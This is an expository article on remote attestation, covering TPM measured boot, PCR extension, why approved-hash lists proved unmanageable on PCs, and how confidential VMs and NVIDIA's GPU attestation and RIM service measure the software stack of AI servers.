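# Approved-Hash Lists in Remote Attestation: Why They Failed on PCs and Whether AI Software Stacks Repeat the Problem

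## How attestation checks a remote machine against approved hashes

Remote attestation lets one computer give another evidence of the software it has loaded. A bank might want this evidence before its systems transact with an outside machine, and a customer renting a server might want it before sending private data there. In the most literal form, binary attestation, the evidence is a set of signed hashes, which are short fingerprints of the exact files the machine loaded. The recipient compares them with hashes it has already approved. On ordinary PCs, the list of approved hashes grew too large for anyone to maintain, and people who work on AI servers disagree about whether the same thing will happen there.

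A computer's own software cannot supply this evidence unaided. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace the hardware approach to the malware of the late 1990s. Malware that runs with the same privileges as an antivirus program can simply switch the program off, and malware in the firmware or the boot loader sits where antivirus software rarely looks. The record of what ran therefore has to live outside main memory. On PCs it lives in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip specified by an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group. The designers wanted the chip to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it passive. It stores what other software sends it and signs reports on request, but it inspects nothing itself. (The specification is still alive: the latest version of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*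 dates from March 2026.)

### Hashes and the boot chain

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a string of fixed length, 160 bits for the older function SHA-1 and 256 bits for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string. It should be infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one, or to create two different files that share a hash, which is called a collision. Researchers have shown that SHA-1 is open to collision attacks. For this reason, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay), a guide for makers and operators of network equipment, recommends the newer TPM 2.0 over TPM 1.2, which can use only SHA-1.

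Hashes do not show how similar two files are, so a mismatch does not reveal whether a driver has one harmless bug fix or a back door.

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, taken before the software runs. When a machine powers on, the processor first runs a small piece of firmware that nobody should be able to rewrite. That code hashes the next part of the firmware, records the result in the TPM, and then hands over control. The firmware does the same to the boot loader, and the boot loader to the operating system's kernel. Each component must be measured and recorded before it runs, because otherwise it could falsify the record. Nothing measures the first piece of code, so everyone has to trust it, and if it is bad, every later measurement is in doubt.

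The Trusted Computing Group's original scheme measured software only up to the boot loader. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004), in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, extended it by adding about 4,000 lines of code to Linux so that the kernel measured programs, libraries and kernel modules as they loaded. Terra, another research design of the time, hashed a virtual machine's disk block by block. A 4-gigabyte disk partition produced about 20 megabytes of hashes, and it was hard to tell what a change in any one of them meant. Sailer's group hashed whole files instead, so a changed hash could at least be traced to a particular program.

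### The extend rule

A running system can load thousands of files, and a TPM has very little memory. So the chip folds the measurements together in a Platform Configuration Register, or PCR, which is the size of a single hash. Software cannot write a value into a PCR directly. It can only send a measurement *m* and ask the chip to extend the register:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Take a register that starts at zero. The firmware measures the boot loader and gets m1, and then the boot loader measures the kernel and gets m2. The register goes through two values:

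- after the boot loader: H(0 || m1)
- after the kernel: H(H(0 || m1) || m2)

If the same two measurements arrived in the opposite order, the register would end at H(H(0 || m2) || m1), a different value because the outer hash has a different input. A PCR value therefore represents a sequence of measurements, so two machines that loaded identical files in different orders will report different values.

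Nobody can undo an extension. Suppose an attacker has replaced the boot loader with a malicious one whose hash is x. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register already holds H(0 || x) when the malicious code starts. That code can send the TPM any value, but the TPM applies the same rule to it. To pass for the genuine boot loader, the code would need some y for which H(H(0 || x) || y) equals H(0 || m1). A hash function should make it infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output; with a 256-bit hash, guessing would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. The other way to change the register is to restart the machine. That clears the register but also returns control to the fixed first stage, which measures the boot loader again.

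A TPM has a set of these registers, and by convention measurements of different kinds of software go into different ones. On PCs, PCR 0 covers the main firmware, PCR 2 the drivers that come with add-in cards, and PCR 4 the operating system's loader. Linux records its own file measurements in PCR 10. Because of this separation, a new network card changes only the value in PCR 2.

Folding can combine the measurements of thousands of files into a single PCR value, and nobody can read the individual measurements back out of it. The machine therefore also keeps an event log that lists each measurement in order, with descriptions such as file names. The log sits in ordinary memory, where malware can edit it.

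### One exchange, step by step

The checking party, or verifier, now wants to know what a remote machine has loaded. In the protocol that Sailer and colleagues set out, which later standards follow closely, the exchange runs like this:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, the nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The machine passes the nonce to its TPM. The TPM signs the PCR values and the nonce together, with a private key that never leaves the chip in usable form. The signed result is a quote.
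3. The machine sends back the quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate that ties the signing key to one particular TPM, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier replays the log. It starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each entry in turn, and compares the final value with the signed PCR.
6. The verifier looks up each entry of the log in its list of approved hashes.

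The nonce stops a machine from reusing a quote it saved before malware got in. The certificate stops it from passing off another machine's quote as its own. The log needs no protection because the verifier replays it and compares the result with the signed value. If malware deletes its own entry, the remaining entries no longer produce that value, and the verifier detects the change.

Steps 1 to 5 use cryptography to establish that the log is authentic and recent, and they work even if the verifier has no prior information about the software. Only step 6 bears on whether the software is any good, and it depends entirely on the information the verifier had beforehand.

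For the early part of the boot, a verifier can skip the log. Firmware, boot loader and kernel load once each in a fixed order, so a vendor can publish the single PCR value that a correct machine should show, and the verifier only has to match it. After the operating system starts, programs load in whatever order users and services call for them. This makes the final value unpredictable, as Fedorkow and colleagues note, so the verifier has to check each file in the log. In 2004, the log of a Linux workstation that one of Sailer's group used for writing, compiling and browsing stayed under 500 entries. A computer can check that many quickly if it has the approved hashes.

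A matching hash shows only that a file was approved when it loaded. If an attacker later takes over the running program, for instance through a malformed network request, its measurement still matches. An attacker can also exploit the time between checks. Suppose a verifier challenges a server before and after a transaction, and both reports are clean. Malware could have taken over just after the first challenge, tampered with the transaction, and rebooted the machine into its clean state before the second. Sailer's group proposed to close this gap with a TPM counter that increases at every restart and never decreases. If the kernel includes the counter in the log, a reboot between challenges means the second log no longer begins with the contents of the first, so the verifier can detect it.

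### The roles

For years, each attestation technology had its own names for the parties involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, settled on a common set in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. In one of the document's use cases, a manufacturer wants to send a valuable machine-learning model to a customer's device, but only if the device is running software that will keep the model secret.

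- The **attester** is the device. It produces evidence, here the quote and the log.
- The **verifier** appraises the evidence and issues a result.
- The **relying party** acts on the result. Here it is the manufacturer's server, which releases the model or withholds it.
- The **endorser** vouches for the hardware, typically by signing a certificate for the chip's key. This is usually the maker of the chip or the device.
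- The **reference value provider** supplies the approved hashes, which are called reference values (older documents often say "golden measurements"). This is usually whoever publishes the software.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, and the manufacturer in the example might well run its own verifier. Where the roles are separate, the device can send its evidence to the verifier and take the result to the relying party, as a traveller carries a passport, or the relying party can forward the device's evidence to the verifier, as an employer orders a background check. Either way, the relying party needs no list of hashes because it trusts the verifier. The verifier and whoever supplies its reference values must know which software is acceptable.

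### Measured boot and secure boot

People often confuse the process described so far, measured boot, with secure boot, which Microsoft introduced on PCs with Windows 8. In secure boot, the firmware checks a digital signature on the boot loader and does not run it if the check fails. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004) stress in *Property Attestation* that measured boot lets untrusted code run and guarantees only that a measurement of the code ends up in the TPM.

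Measured boot suits remote checking because it lets each remote party apply its own standard to the same record. Secure boot enforces a rule stored on the machine and gives an outsider no proof of what happened. Outsiders may also want different rules. One may insist on last week's security patch, while another cares only that a particular database is running. Sailer's group considered letting remote parties set the boot rules but rejected the idea, because anyone with that power could stop the machine from starting. Osborn and Challener call measured boot "a much more comprehensive security measure" than Microsoft's secure boot. That seems right about how much it covers, but it protects nobody unless someone reads the report and acts on it. A machine can use both, and PCR 7 records which keys and settings secure boot used.

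### The same pattern in the cloud

A customer who rents a virtual machine may also worry that the cloud operator, which controls the physical computer, could ordinarily read the customer's memory. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that the processor shields from its host. In Intel's version, TDX, the processor encrypts the VM's memory and isolates its register state, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. Measurement closely follows the TPM pattern. A CPU-attested software module measures the VM's initial contents into a register called MRTD, and later boot stages are measured into four more registers that, much like PCRs, software can extend but not overwrite. Another protected component signs the report, as Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes. AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, also measures the VM's initial memory and includes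 the result in a signed report. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) calls the common scheme "measurement-and-comparison" and finds it throughout this family of technologies, including in containers running inside confidential VMs. Different components take and sign the measurements, but the customer still receives a set of hashes and has to recognise them.

### What the verifier has to know already

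Fedorkow and colleagues write that the "critical part of the process" is letting the verifier decide whether the measurements are the right ones. For network equipment, they say the software's supplier should publish the reference values for each release in a signed file called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). If the program is open source and its build gives the same bits every time, a verifier can instead compile it and compute the hash itself. If only the finished program is public, the verifier can download and hash it. Imamura points out that if nobody outside the vendor can obtain a proprietary program, the verifier has to accept the vendor's hashes, and a match then shows only that something with that hash is running.

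A mismatch is harder to interpret. According to Sailer and colleagues, an unfamiliar hash can come from a new version of a known program, an unknown program, or manipulated code. The verifier can't determine which from the hash alone. If it rejects every unfamiliar hash, it will lock out machines that have just installed a security update, but if it accepts them, it may let manipulated code through. To avoid both problems, it must have the right hash on its list before the machine reports it. Poritz and colleagues point out that, for a varied population of machines, this means knowing every possible hash of every component, in every combination, on any machine the verifier may have to check.

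## Why lists of approved hashes became unmanageable on PCs

Two groups at IBM reached opposite conclusions about approved-hash lists in 2004. At the Watson research centre, Sailer and colleagues called fingerprinting all of a Linux machine's running software "surprisingly tractable". At the Zurich laboratory, Poritz and colleagues argued that the approach would not scale beyond fairly closed environments. But the Watson group was counting the hashes in one machine's report, while the Zurich group was thinking of all the hashes a verifier would have to recognise.

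### Why it looked tractable

In the Watson group's tests, the log of loaded files soon levelled off, even though an operating system loads files almost continuously. A standard Red Hat 9 system with a graphical desktop had 500 to 600 log entries after about a week, including 60 to 100 for shell scripts. A typical web server had about 250. At 20 bytes per SHA-1 hash, the hashes for 600 entries take up 12 kilobytes, compared with Terra's 20 megabytes.

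The log stays short because the kernel keeps track of which files it has hashed and adds an entry only when the contents are new. In more than 99.9% of cases, it had already measured the file and nothing had changed, so the check took 0.08 microseconds. Measuring a new file took about 5 milliseconds, largely because the kernel had to wait for the TPM, but users would not notice even that delay.

In *Attestation in Trusted Computing*, a review of the field from Royal Holloway, University of London, Lee-Thorp (2010) objected that this shortcut departs from the Trusted Computing Group's design, which records every event. If a program runs twice, the log lists it only once, and it doesn't record when a program stops. The objection is fair as a criticism of how well the log describes the machine's current state, but it doesn't affect the claim that one machine loads a manageable number of distinct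 files.

In its conclusion, the Watson group also limited the claim to "non-development systems", meaning machines on which nobody is writing software. Programmers produce new executable files all day, and each new version adds an entry to the log when it runs. An attacker could deliberately create and run new files to lengthen the log. The group therefore suggested a maximum log length, beyond which the machine would keep running but could no longer pass a check.

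### What the rootkit test assumed

To test whether the system could detect an attack, the group installed lrk5, a well-known Linux rootkit. A rootkit replaces parts of a system with altered copies that hide an intruder. On the clean machine, entry 110 of the log was syslogd, the program that records system messages. After the attack, a second syslogd appeared at entry 525 with a different hash. The group concluded that its system could reliably detect such attacks.

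The test worked because the group had measured the clean machine first. A verifier without those earlier measurements would have found two different hashes under the name syslogd, and a bug fix could equally have caused the difference. To rule that out, it would need the hash of every version of syslogd that a Linux distributor has built and released, and likewise for each of the other 500 or so files.

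The paper assumes that the challenger, its term for the verifier, "can safely decide" which measurements to trust, because it has a list or because trusted parties have signed the good values. It also sketches how to maintain the list. The verifier would measure each program update itself and add the result, and it might reclassify old versions as distrusted once someone found a vulnerability in them. The experiments did not test how much work maintaining the list would be for a varied population of machines.

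Even small gaps in a list of approved hashes can cause a verifier to reject many healthy machines. Suppose that the list lacks one in every thousand of the files that healthy machines load, that the gaps fall at random, and that the verifier rejects any machine with an unknown hash. A healthy machine that has loaded 500 files then passes with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the verifier rejects roughly four in ten healthy machines. In practice, the gaps would cluster in the newest releases, so recently patched machines would be the most likely to fail.

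Vendors could not have supplied some of the hashes. A program that someone compiles at home may have a hash that exists nowhere else, and configuration files differ from site to site for good reasons. Even a standard configuration file proves little, since a user can start the Apache web server with an option that makes it read a different one. Sailer's group thought it useless to measure constantly changing data, such as customers' requests or a database of orders, because the verifier could not predict good values. The group considered its system better suited to finding particular integrity faults than to proving a whole machine sound.

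### The objections from Zurich

In the scheme that Poritz and colleagues criticised, the verifier would consult signed directories, such as a software company's database of hashes for its latest products, so it would not have to collect every hash itself. Poritz and colleagues still expected the number of acceptable configurations to be hard to manage, except in fleets with only a few stable ones. They also raised two other objections.

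Privacy was one problem. The Trusted Computing Group had designed a protocol, Direct Anonymous Attestation, that lets a machine prove it has a genuine TPM without revealing which one. A full inventory of the machine's software partly defeats this, because an unusual combination of programs can identify the owner. Sailer's group had pointed out that the attesting machine controls who receives its log. That helps against eavesdroppers but does little for someone who must hand over the log to use a service.

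The other objection was that hash lists favour established products. A verifier that expects a particular hash in effect requires a particular vendor's product, and a rival product with equal or better security fails the check. This follows from the problem of scale, because the easiest way to keep a list short is to approve a few popular products and refuse everything else. The Zurich group proposed that machines prove security properties instead.

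Poritz and colleagues argued from the structure of the problem and did not estimate how many hashes a verifier would need. The Watson group's numbers don't refute that argument, though, because the size of a 500-entry log doesn't indicate how many different logs healthy machines might send.

### What later work found

*Challenges for Trusted Computing* (Balfe, Gallery and colleagues, 2008) lists the practical use and verification of attestation evidence among the main obstacles to trusted computing. Checking the evidence was quick. VPN software, for example, later used the Linux measurements to decide within seconds whether to admit a computer to a network. But it was hard to know what to check the evidence against, and Lee-Thorp gives the most detailed account of why.

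He attributes much of the problem to patching. Modern systems are patched and upgraded often, and different components can be at different patch levels, so the number of possible configurations grows rapidly even if the verifier checks only one suite of named software. He thinks the number could be substantial even inside a company that controls its own computers.

Lee-Thorp considers listing forbidden software instead of approved software, and finds neither list sufficient. With an approved list, the verifier will encounter programs that aren't on it, some of which are harmless. A forbidden list would have to include every malicious hash in advance, and an attacker can produce a new one by changing a single bit. Either way, the verifier still needs a policy for software that isn't on its list.

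The verifier can't easily ignore most of the software either. On an ordinary operating system, one program can often interfere with another, so a verifier that cares only about a web server still has to consider everything else on the machine. Members of Sailer's group later built a version called PRIMA, which used the system's access rules to work out which programs could influence the one that mattered. This reduced the number of measurements, but the verifier also had to check the access rules, a list of trusted users and processes, and the code that belonged to each. Lee-Thorp judged that this added as much complexity for the verifier as it removed.

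The verifier also has to know what each program does in the measurement system. A shell is the program that runs typed commands and scripts, and the kernel cannot distinguish a script from any other file the shell reads. Sailer's group therefore modified the bash shell to measure scripts before running them. A verifier that relies on those measurements must reject the normal version of bash, which runs scripts without recording them, even though it is a genuine, untampered program from a reputable supplier. The verifier could not learn this from a library of known files, however complete.

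The Trusted Computing Group planned for manufacturers to supply approved hashes in "validation credentials", signed documents that describe a component and give its hash. But Lee-Thorp reports that, under the guidance of the time, manufacturers were expected to issue credentials mainly for security-sensitive components, while the Linux system recorded every program and library. The credentials would therefore have covered only a small part of the log, all of which the verifier had to judge. A specialist service could judge logs on verifiers' behalf, but it would need the same hashes and would have to be online whenever anyone wanted to check a machine.

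He concluded that the attempt to retrofit attestation to commodity operating systems and conventional hardware "has been unsuccessful". He also complained that reports of practical experience were scarce, so his judgement rests on published designs and a few prototypes, with little data from large deployments. He still thought hashes were well suited to low-level components such as firmware, boot loaders and device drivers, and he wanted designers to shrink the part of the machine that has to be checked. Some processors, for example, have an instruction that starts a fresh chain of measurements after the machine has booted. The resulting log typically has two entries, one for a small secure loader and one for the code it starts.

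The blogger mjg59, who worked on attestation for server clusters at the software company CoreOS, similarly wrote that systems and configurations vary so much that nobody can know what a legitimate set of hashes is outside very controlled circumstances. Remote attestation had therefore stayed mostly inside organisations, which can at least find out what they have installed on their own laptops. Some used it when employees logged in to the company VPN.

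### Firmware that outsiders cannot interpret

Lee-Thorp's hopes for low-level components have also met difficulties. By April 2026, practically every business laptop and server contained a TPM, but according to Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, there had never been a public database of known-good measurements. The post is one practitioner's account, written after several large deployments of measured boot, and covers the early boot stages, where one would expect the fewest surprises.

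Firmware hashes are the hardest to manage. A log entry for a piece of firmware often gives only a hash, a memory address and a size, with no indication of what the firmware is for. Boot Guard, Intel's mechanism for protecting the first firmware that runs, takes measurements using methods that Intel discloses only under a confidentiality agreement. Dell adds its own configuration data to PCR 6 in an undocumented format. A verifier can confirm that these hashes are authentic, but it has no file from which to reproduce them. It can only copy the values from a machine presumed clean and check for them later. If someone had already tampered with that machine, the bad values go onto the list.

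The hash in a log entry doesn't cover the description beside it, so malware can change the description without changing the signed PCR value. The 2004 Linux design had the same weakness because it kept file names in the log but left them out of the measurement. A verifier therefore can't trust the description of a hash it doesn't recognise, which is the only case where it would need one.

### Boots that differ on the same machine

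Unmitigated Risk reports that two boots of identical software on identical hardware can end with different PCR values, because drivers may start or peripherals may respond in a different order, which changes the order in which measurements are recorded. The post quotes the Trusted Computing Group's specification on operating-system boot code: "there may never be a single 'known good' PCR value". Fedorkow and colleagues could assume a fixed early sequence for the network equipment they were writing about, but on a PC, even a willing vendor might have no single correct value to publish.

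Routine maintenance changes the values too. PCR 0 reflects the firmware version, patches to the processor's internal code and some of the early boot settings, so updating any of these changes its value. Recent Linux distributions often combine the kernel and its temporary startup disk in one signed file, the Unified Kernel Image. The measurements can then be stored in PCR 8, 9, 11 or 12, depending on the distribution and its boot settings. The values a verifier should expect therefore depend on how each distribution uses the registers, and even a small fleet can have dozens of valid combinations for one model of computer.

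### Vendors who publish nothing

Vendors can publish reference values in formats such as the Trusted Computing Group's Reference Integrity Manifests or CoRIM, a compact alternative developed by an IETF working group. According to Unmitigated Risk, the guide by Fedorkow and colleagues says that software suppliers "MUST" make signed reference values available. That requirement applies only to those who choose to follow the IETF document, and Unmitigated Risk finds that most manufacturers do not publish them.

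Manufacturers have little incentive to publish these values because they would have to prepare and sign them for every release, while most of the benefit would go to their customers' security teams. Thousands of organisations now each work out the same values themselves. The post compares this with website certificates, where companies went years without common rules or a shared database of trusted authorities before agreeing on both, and predicts that attestation could go the same way. That seems plausible for firmware and packaged operating systems. If Dell published a hash for each firmware release, a verifier could look it up instead of guessing. But publication would not make drivers start in a consistent order, or supply hashes for programs that a customer compiled.

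In the meantime, an organisation that wants to use measured boot sets up a machine that it trusts, records the measurements and treats them as its reference values. It has to do this again before each update reaches the rest of its computers, or they will fail the check. How the verifier then uses the values varies. From the strictest practice to the loosest, the post describes four:

- **Exact match.** The verifier accepts only PCR values on a fixed list. Any update to a measured component breaks the match, so this is practical only where one software image always gives one measurement.
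- **Rules for the event log.** The verifier replays the log and applies rules to the entries, such as whether secure boot was on, whether the firmware version is an approved one, and whether a trusted key signed the kernel.
- **Signed baseline.** The security team signs a new set of values after each update, and the verifier accepts any set that carries the team's signature.
- **Identity only.** The verifier checks that it is talking to a known TPM and ignores the software.

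The documentation for Keylime, an open-source attestation system, describes direct matching of PCR values as "only useful when the boot chain does not change often". The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft evaluate properties of the event log instead of matching whole PCR values. With this approach, when a firmware update changes one entry, the rules for the other entries still hold.

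Rules of this kind reduce the verifier's work by leaving part of the decision to someone else. If the rule requires the kernel to be signed with a trusted key, the verifier doesn't need a new hash for each new release. But it will also accept older signed kernels, even those with security holes discovered since their release, unless someone keeps a list of versions to refuse.

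## What is measured on an AI server, layer by layer

An AI server runs much the same software as any other Linux machine, but it also has a GPU with its own processors, firmware and boot sequence. To protect private data on a rented server, a customer can combine a confidential VM with a GPU that supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as GPU generations that support it. The customer needs both because the confidential VM has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the encrypted channel to it (Intel, 2026). A verifier therefore has to check two signed reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU.

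Some software on an AI server doesn't need to be on the approved-hash list. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model in which an attacker may control the physical machine's boot firmware, its operating system and its hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines (VMs). The hardware is supposed to protect the VM anyway, so the verifier needs no approved hashes for any of the three. The list can therefore leave out the host firmware, which caused so much trouble on PCs, although the VM has virtual firmware of its own.

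The remaining layers run from the processor's firmware up to the AI model. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which programs use to run calculations on the GPU, sit above the guest operating system (the one inside the VM). The next layers are a framework such as PyTorch, in which developers write and run models, and a server program that trains the model or answers requests. Operators usually package all three in a container image, a bundle of a program and the files it needs. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are often in separate files.

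| Layer | What measures it | Where the result appears | Who supplies the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU firmware and microcode | The processor's security hardware | Version numbers in the CPU's signed report | AMD or Intel; the verifier sets a minimum version |
| GPU fuses and VBIOS (the firmware on the card) | The GPU | Hashes in the GPU's signed report | NVIDIA |
| GPU firmware loaded by the driver | The GPU | Hashes in the GPU's signed report | NVIDIA, in its "driver" manifest |
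| GPU kernel driver | The guest kernel, or a verified disk | The VM's file log or boot measurements | Whoever builds the VM image |
| Guest operating system | The CPU at launch, then each boot stage | Launch measurement and runtime registers | Whoever builds the virtual firmware and the VM image |
| CUDA libraries | The container digest, file log or verified disk | Container policy, file log or boot measurements | Whoever builds the images |
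| Framework, such as PyTorch | The container digest or file log | Container policy or file log | Whoever builds the container image |
| Inference or training server | The container digest or file log | Container policy or file log | Whoever builds the container image |
| Container image | Software inside the VM | A policy whose hash is in the CPU's report | Whoever operates the workload |
| Model weights | Often only an integrity check during decryption | A digest, if the software records one | The model's owner |

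CPU firmware needs no list of hashes, because the CPU's report contains version numbers for the firmware and microcode, and the verifier can set a minimum. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, which lets a newer release pass without anyone adding an entry. The framework is a review draft from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and two companies, and it describes what evidence systems should collect, which is often more than they collect now.

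### How a verifier checks the GPU

An NVIDIA GPU starts in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next. Some of the firmware is on the card, and some arrives later from the VM. Gu and colleagues traced how the firmware from the VM is loaded. NVIDIA's kernel driver, running in the guest operating system, unpacks two firmware images shipped with each driver release and places them in memory. A security processor on the GPU verifies and starts the first image, which then verifies and loads the second. The GPU therefore rejects firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, even if nobody requests an attestation report. Attestation also lets a remote party find out which signed firmware is running and in what configuration.

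The group worked with an H100, a Hopper GPU, and intercepted calls in the driver and in NVIDIA's verification tool. The check runs as follows:

1. The verifier, which can run inside the VM, collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU: one for the key that signs its reports and one for its permanent identity key, which NVIDIA burned into the chip. The kernel driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
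2. The verifier replaces that root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether any certificate is no longer valid.
3. The verifier requests a report and checks its signature and nonce. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block of data identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
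4. Using those versions, the verifier fetches two Reference Integrity Manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks their signatures and confirms that their versions match the GPU's.
5. The verifier combines the accepted values from both manifests and compares them with the report, record by record. One mismatch is enough for it to conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.
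6. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU's confidential-computing mode to "ready".

The GPU derives the key that signs the report partly from measurements of its own firmware. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results a verifier can return, the verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the key's certificate matches the report. It also checks that the two manifests do not both have an active value for the same record number, because it could then have conflicting values for one measurement.

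This is easier to appraise than a TPM's event log. Every record has a fixed number, so the verifier can compare it directly with the manifest without replaying anything.

Finding out what the records mean is much harder. In the example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, each entry has a generic name such as "Measurement_0" or "Measurement_1", a hash, a flag that shows whether the entry is active, and a count of acceptable alternatives. NVIDIA lists six kinds of thing that the GPU measures: fixed hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, hardware state at start-up, state during operation, microcode supplied by the driver, and signed proprietary data. But the names do not show which of these a record covers, so an outsider can see that a record fails to match without knowing which component changed. The cause can even be a physical change to the chip, as NVIDIA reports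 that a memory repair that blows fuses alters the measurements.

Gu's group had the same difficulty with the GPU as a whole. NVIDIA attributes attestation to one of the chip's security processors in a talk and to another in its patents, and the group could not determine from outside which is correct. Their account is therefore strongest on the messages between the GPU and the VM, which are the ones they could observe and the ones that matter to a verifier.

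A valid GPU report does not show which CPU the GPU is working with, so someone could pair a genuine CPU report with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine. To address this, Spina and colleagues require the GPU's nonce to be a fixed function of the inputs to the CPU's nonce, such as the verifier's challenge and the key that protects the connection. The verifier can then calculate the expected GPU nonce and reject a report made for another session.

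AI servers often have eight GPUs, and each GPU produces its own report. Under the MITRE framework, if one GPU fails attestation, the whole server fails. Intel's verification service accepts evidence from the CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request. It checks the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Customers can have Intel's service use a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still gets its manifests and revocation information from NVIDIA.

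### The RIM service

The manifests come from NVIDIA's RIM service, an online library that opened in August 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. Unmitigated Risk found that PC firmware lacked this sort of database. NVIDIA generates the GPU manifests when it builds each driver or VBIOS, so the reference values come from the same build process as the software.

Each manifest covers one version of one product, and its identifier is predictable. NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 identifies the manifest for driver version 535.104.05 on the GH100, a Hopper chip. A VBIOS identifier also includes details of the circuit board, because different boards carry different firmware. If the service has no manifest for a version, the check fails. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests that the usual reason is that confidential computing does not support that version, and tells users not to run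 versions that keep failing. A working driver can therefore be unusable on a machine that has to pass attestation.

The service holds manifests in two formats. All driver and VBIOS manifests for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use SWID, an XML format for software identification that the Trusted Computing Group adapted for reference values. Manifests for NVIDIA's network hardware use CoRIM, the more compact format from the IETF working group. An April 2025 page on the IETF's wiki listed only one product with CoRIM manifests, the ConnectX-7 network card. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards and the BlueField-3, a network card with its own general-purpose processors.

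Although the manifests share a format, a program cannot simply collect measurements from many of them and sort them by product. In the one ConnectX-7 manifest examined on the wiki page, the measurements do not identify the product they belong to, so a program has to work that out from the identifier of the surrounding file.

Large models run across many servers, and network cards carry the data between them. NVIDIA documents each of the ConnectX-8 network card's measurements individually, which it does not do for GPUs. The card reports hashes of its firmware, its hardware configuration, and settings from both NVIDIA and the server's manufacturer. A manifest gives reference values for most of these. It omits hardware settings specific to an individual card, because no published value could match every card. Its reference value for debugging permissions has every bit clear, so a card with debugging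 enabled would not match.

The service also has manifests for NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs in a server. NVIDIA lists a newer switch, the NVLink6, as supporting attestation. But the naming scheme in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* has no category for CUDA libraries or for PyTorch, which is not an NVIDIA product. NVIDIA's published values cover hardware and its firmware, so a customer has to get reference values for the rest of the stack elsewhere.

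### What the "driver" manifest covers

In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that a GPU still passed its check after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver for an unrelated investigation. This surprised the user, who had assumed, as is easy to do, that the driver manifest contains hashes of the driver.

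Someone replied that the manifest covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and added, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The thread does not make clear who wrote this, but other evidence supports it. NVIDIA's list of measured components describes the driver entry as microcode that the GPU loads and executes, and Gu and colleagues found that this firmware normally comes packaged with the driver. The two therefore share a version number, which probably explains the confusing name.

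The GPU cannot hash the kernel driver, because the driver runs on the CPU, in VM memory that attached devices cannot read. The GPU can hash the code that runs on the GPU itself, and it can include a driver version number in its report, but a modified driver can keep the original's version number.

The kernel driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the VM and the GPU, so a customer who checks only the GPU's report knows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether the driver is trustworthy. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends GPU attestation for the device and Secure Boot for the driver, so that the guest loads only drivers signed by the Linux distribution. Secure Boot checks who signed the driver, not whether it has a particular hash, so a remote party cannot tell from this check alone which signed driver is running.

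CUDA and the framework are further still from the GPU's report. The confidential VM has to account for them, along with the kernel driver.

### How the confidential VM covers the rest

On Google Cloud's Intel TDX machines, the CPU's launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware. Measurements of the later boot stages go into TDX's runtime registers (RTMRs), and programs in the running system can add their own measurements to the last register, RTMR[3].

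AMD's SEV-SNP has a launch measurement but no equivalent set of runtime registers, so its VMs use a virtual TPM, a software version of the chip. Google manages the virtual TPM on Google Cloud, so a customer who relies on it for the boot record has to trust Google as well as AMD. Imamura describes an alternative that runs the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system, so neither the guest nor the cloud operator's hypervisor can rewrite its registers.

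At this point the verifier has evidence about the firmware, boot loader and kernel, but not about most of the files on the disk. Linux offers two main ways to cover those.

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the kernel feature that grew out of the work by Sailer and colleagues, still works much as it did in 2004, but in a confidential VM the register that protects its log is a PCR in the virtual TPM or one of the RTMRs. A local policy determines which files the kernel measures. The verifier can apply rules to particular paths, accept any hash from a range of versions, or reject library versions with known security holes.

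IMA can record the GPU's kernel driver, the CUDA libraries and PyTorch's compiled components individually if the policy covers them. Python code is harder to measure. Much of PyTorch, and nearly all of the code that people write with it, consists of text files that the Python interpreter reads, and the kernel can't distinguish reading a program from reading data. Shell scripts posed the same problem in Sailer's experiments. A policy can make IMA measure files that programs read, but the log then also fills with entries for ordinary data files.

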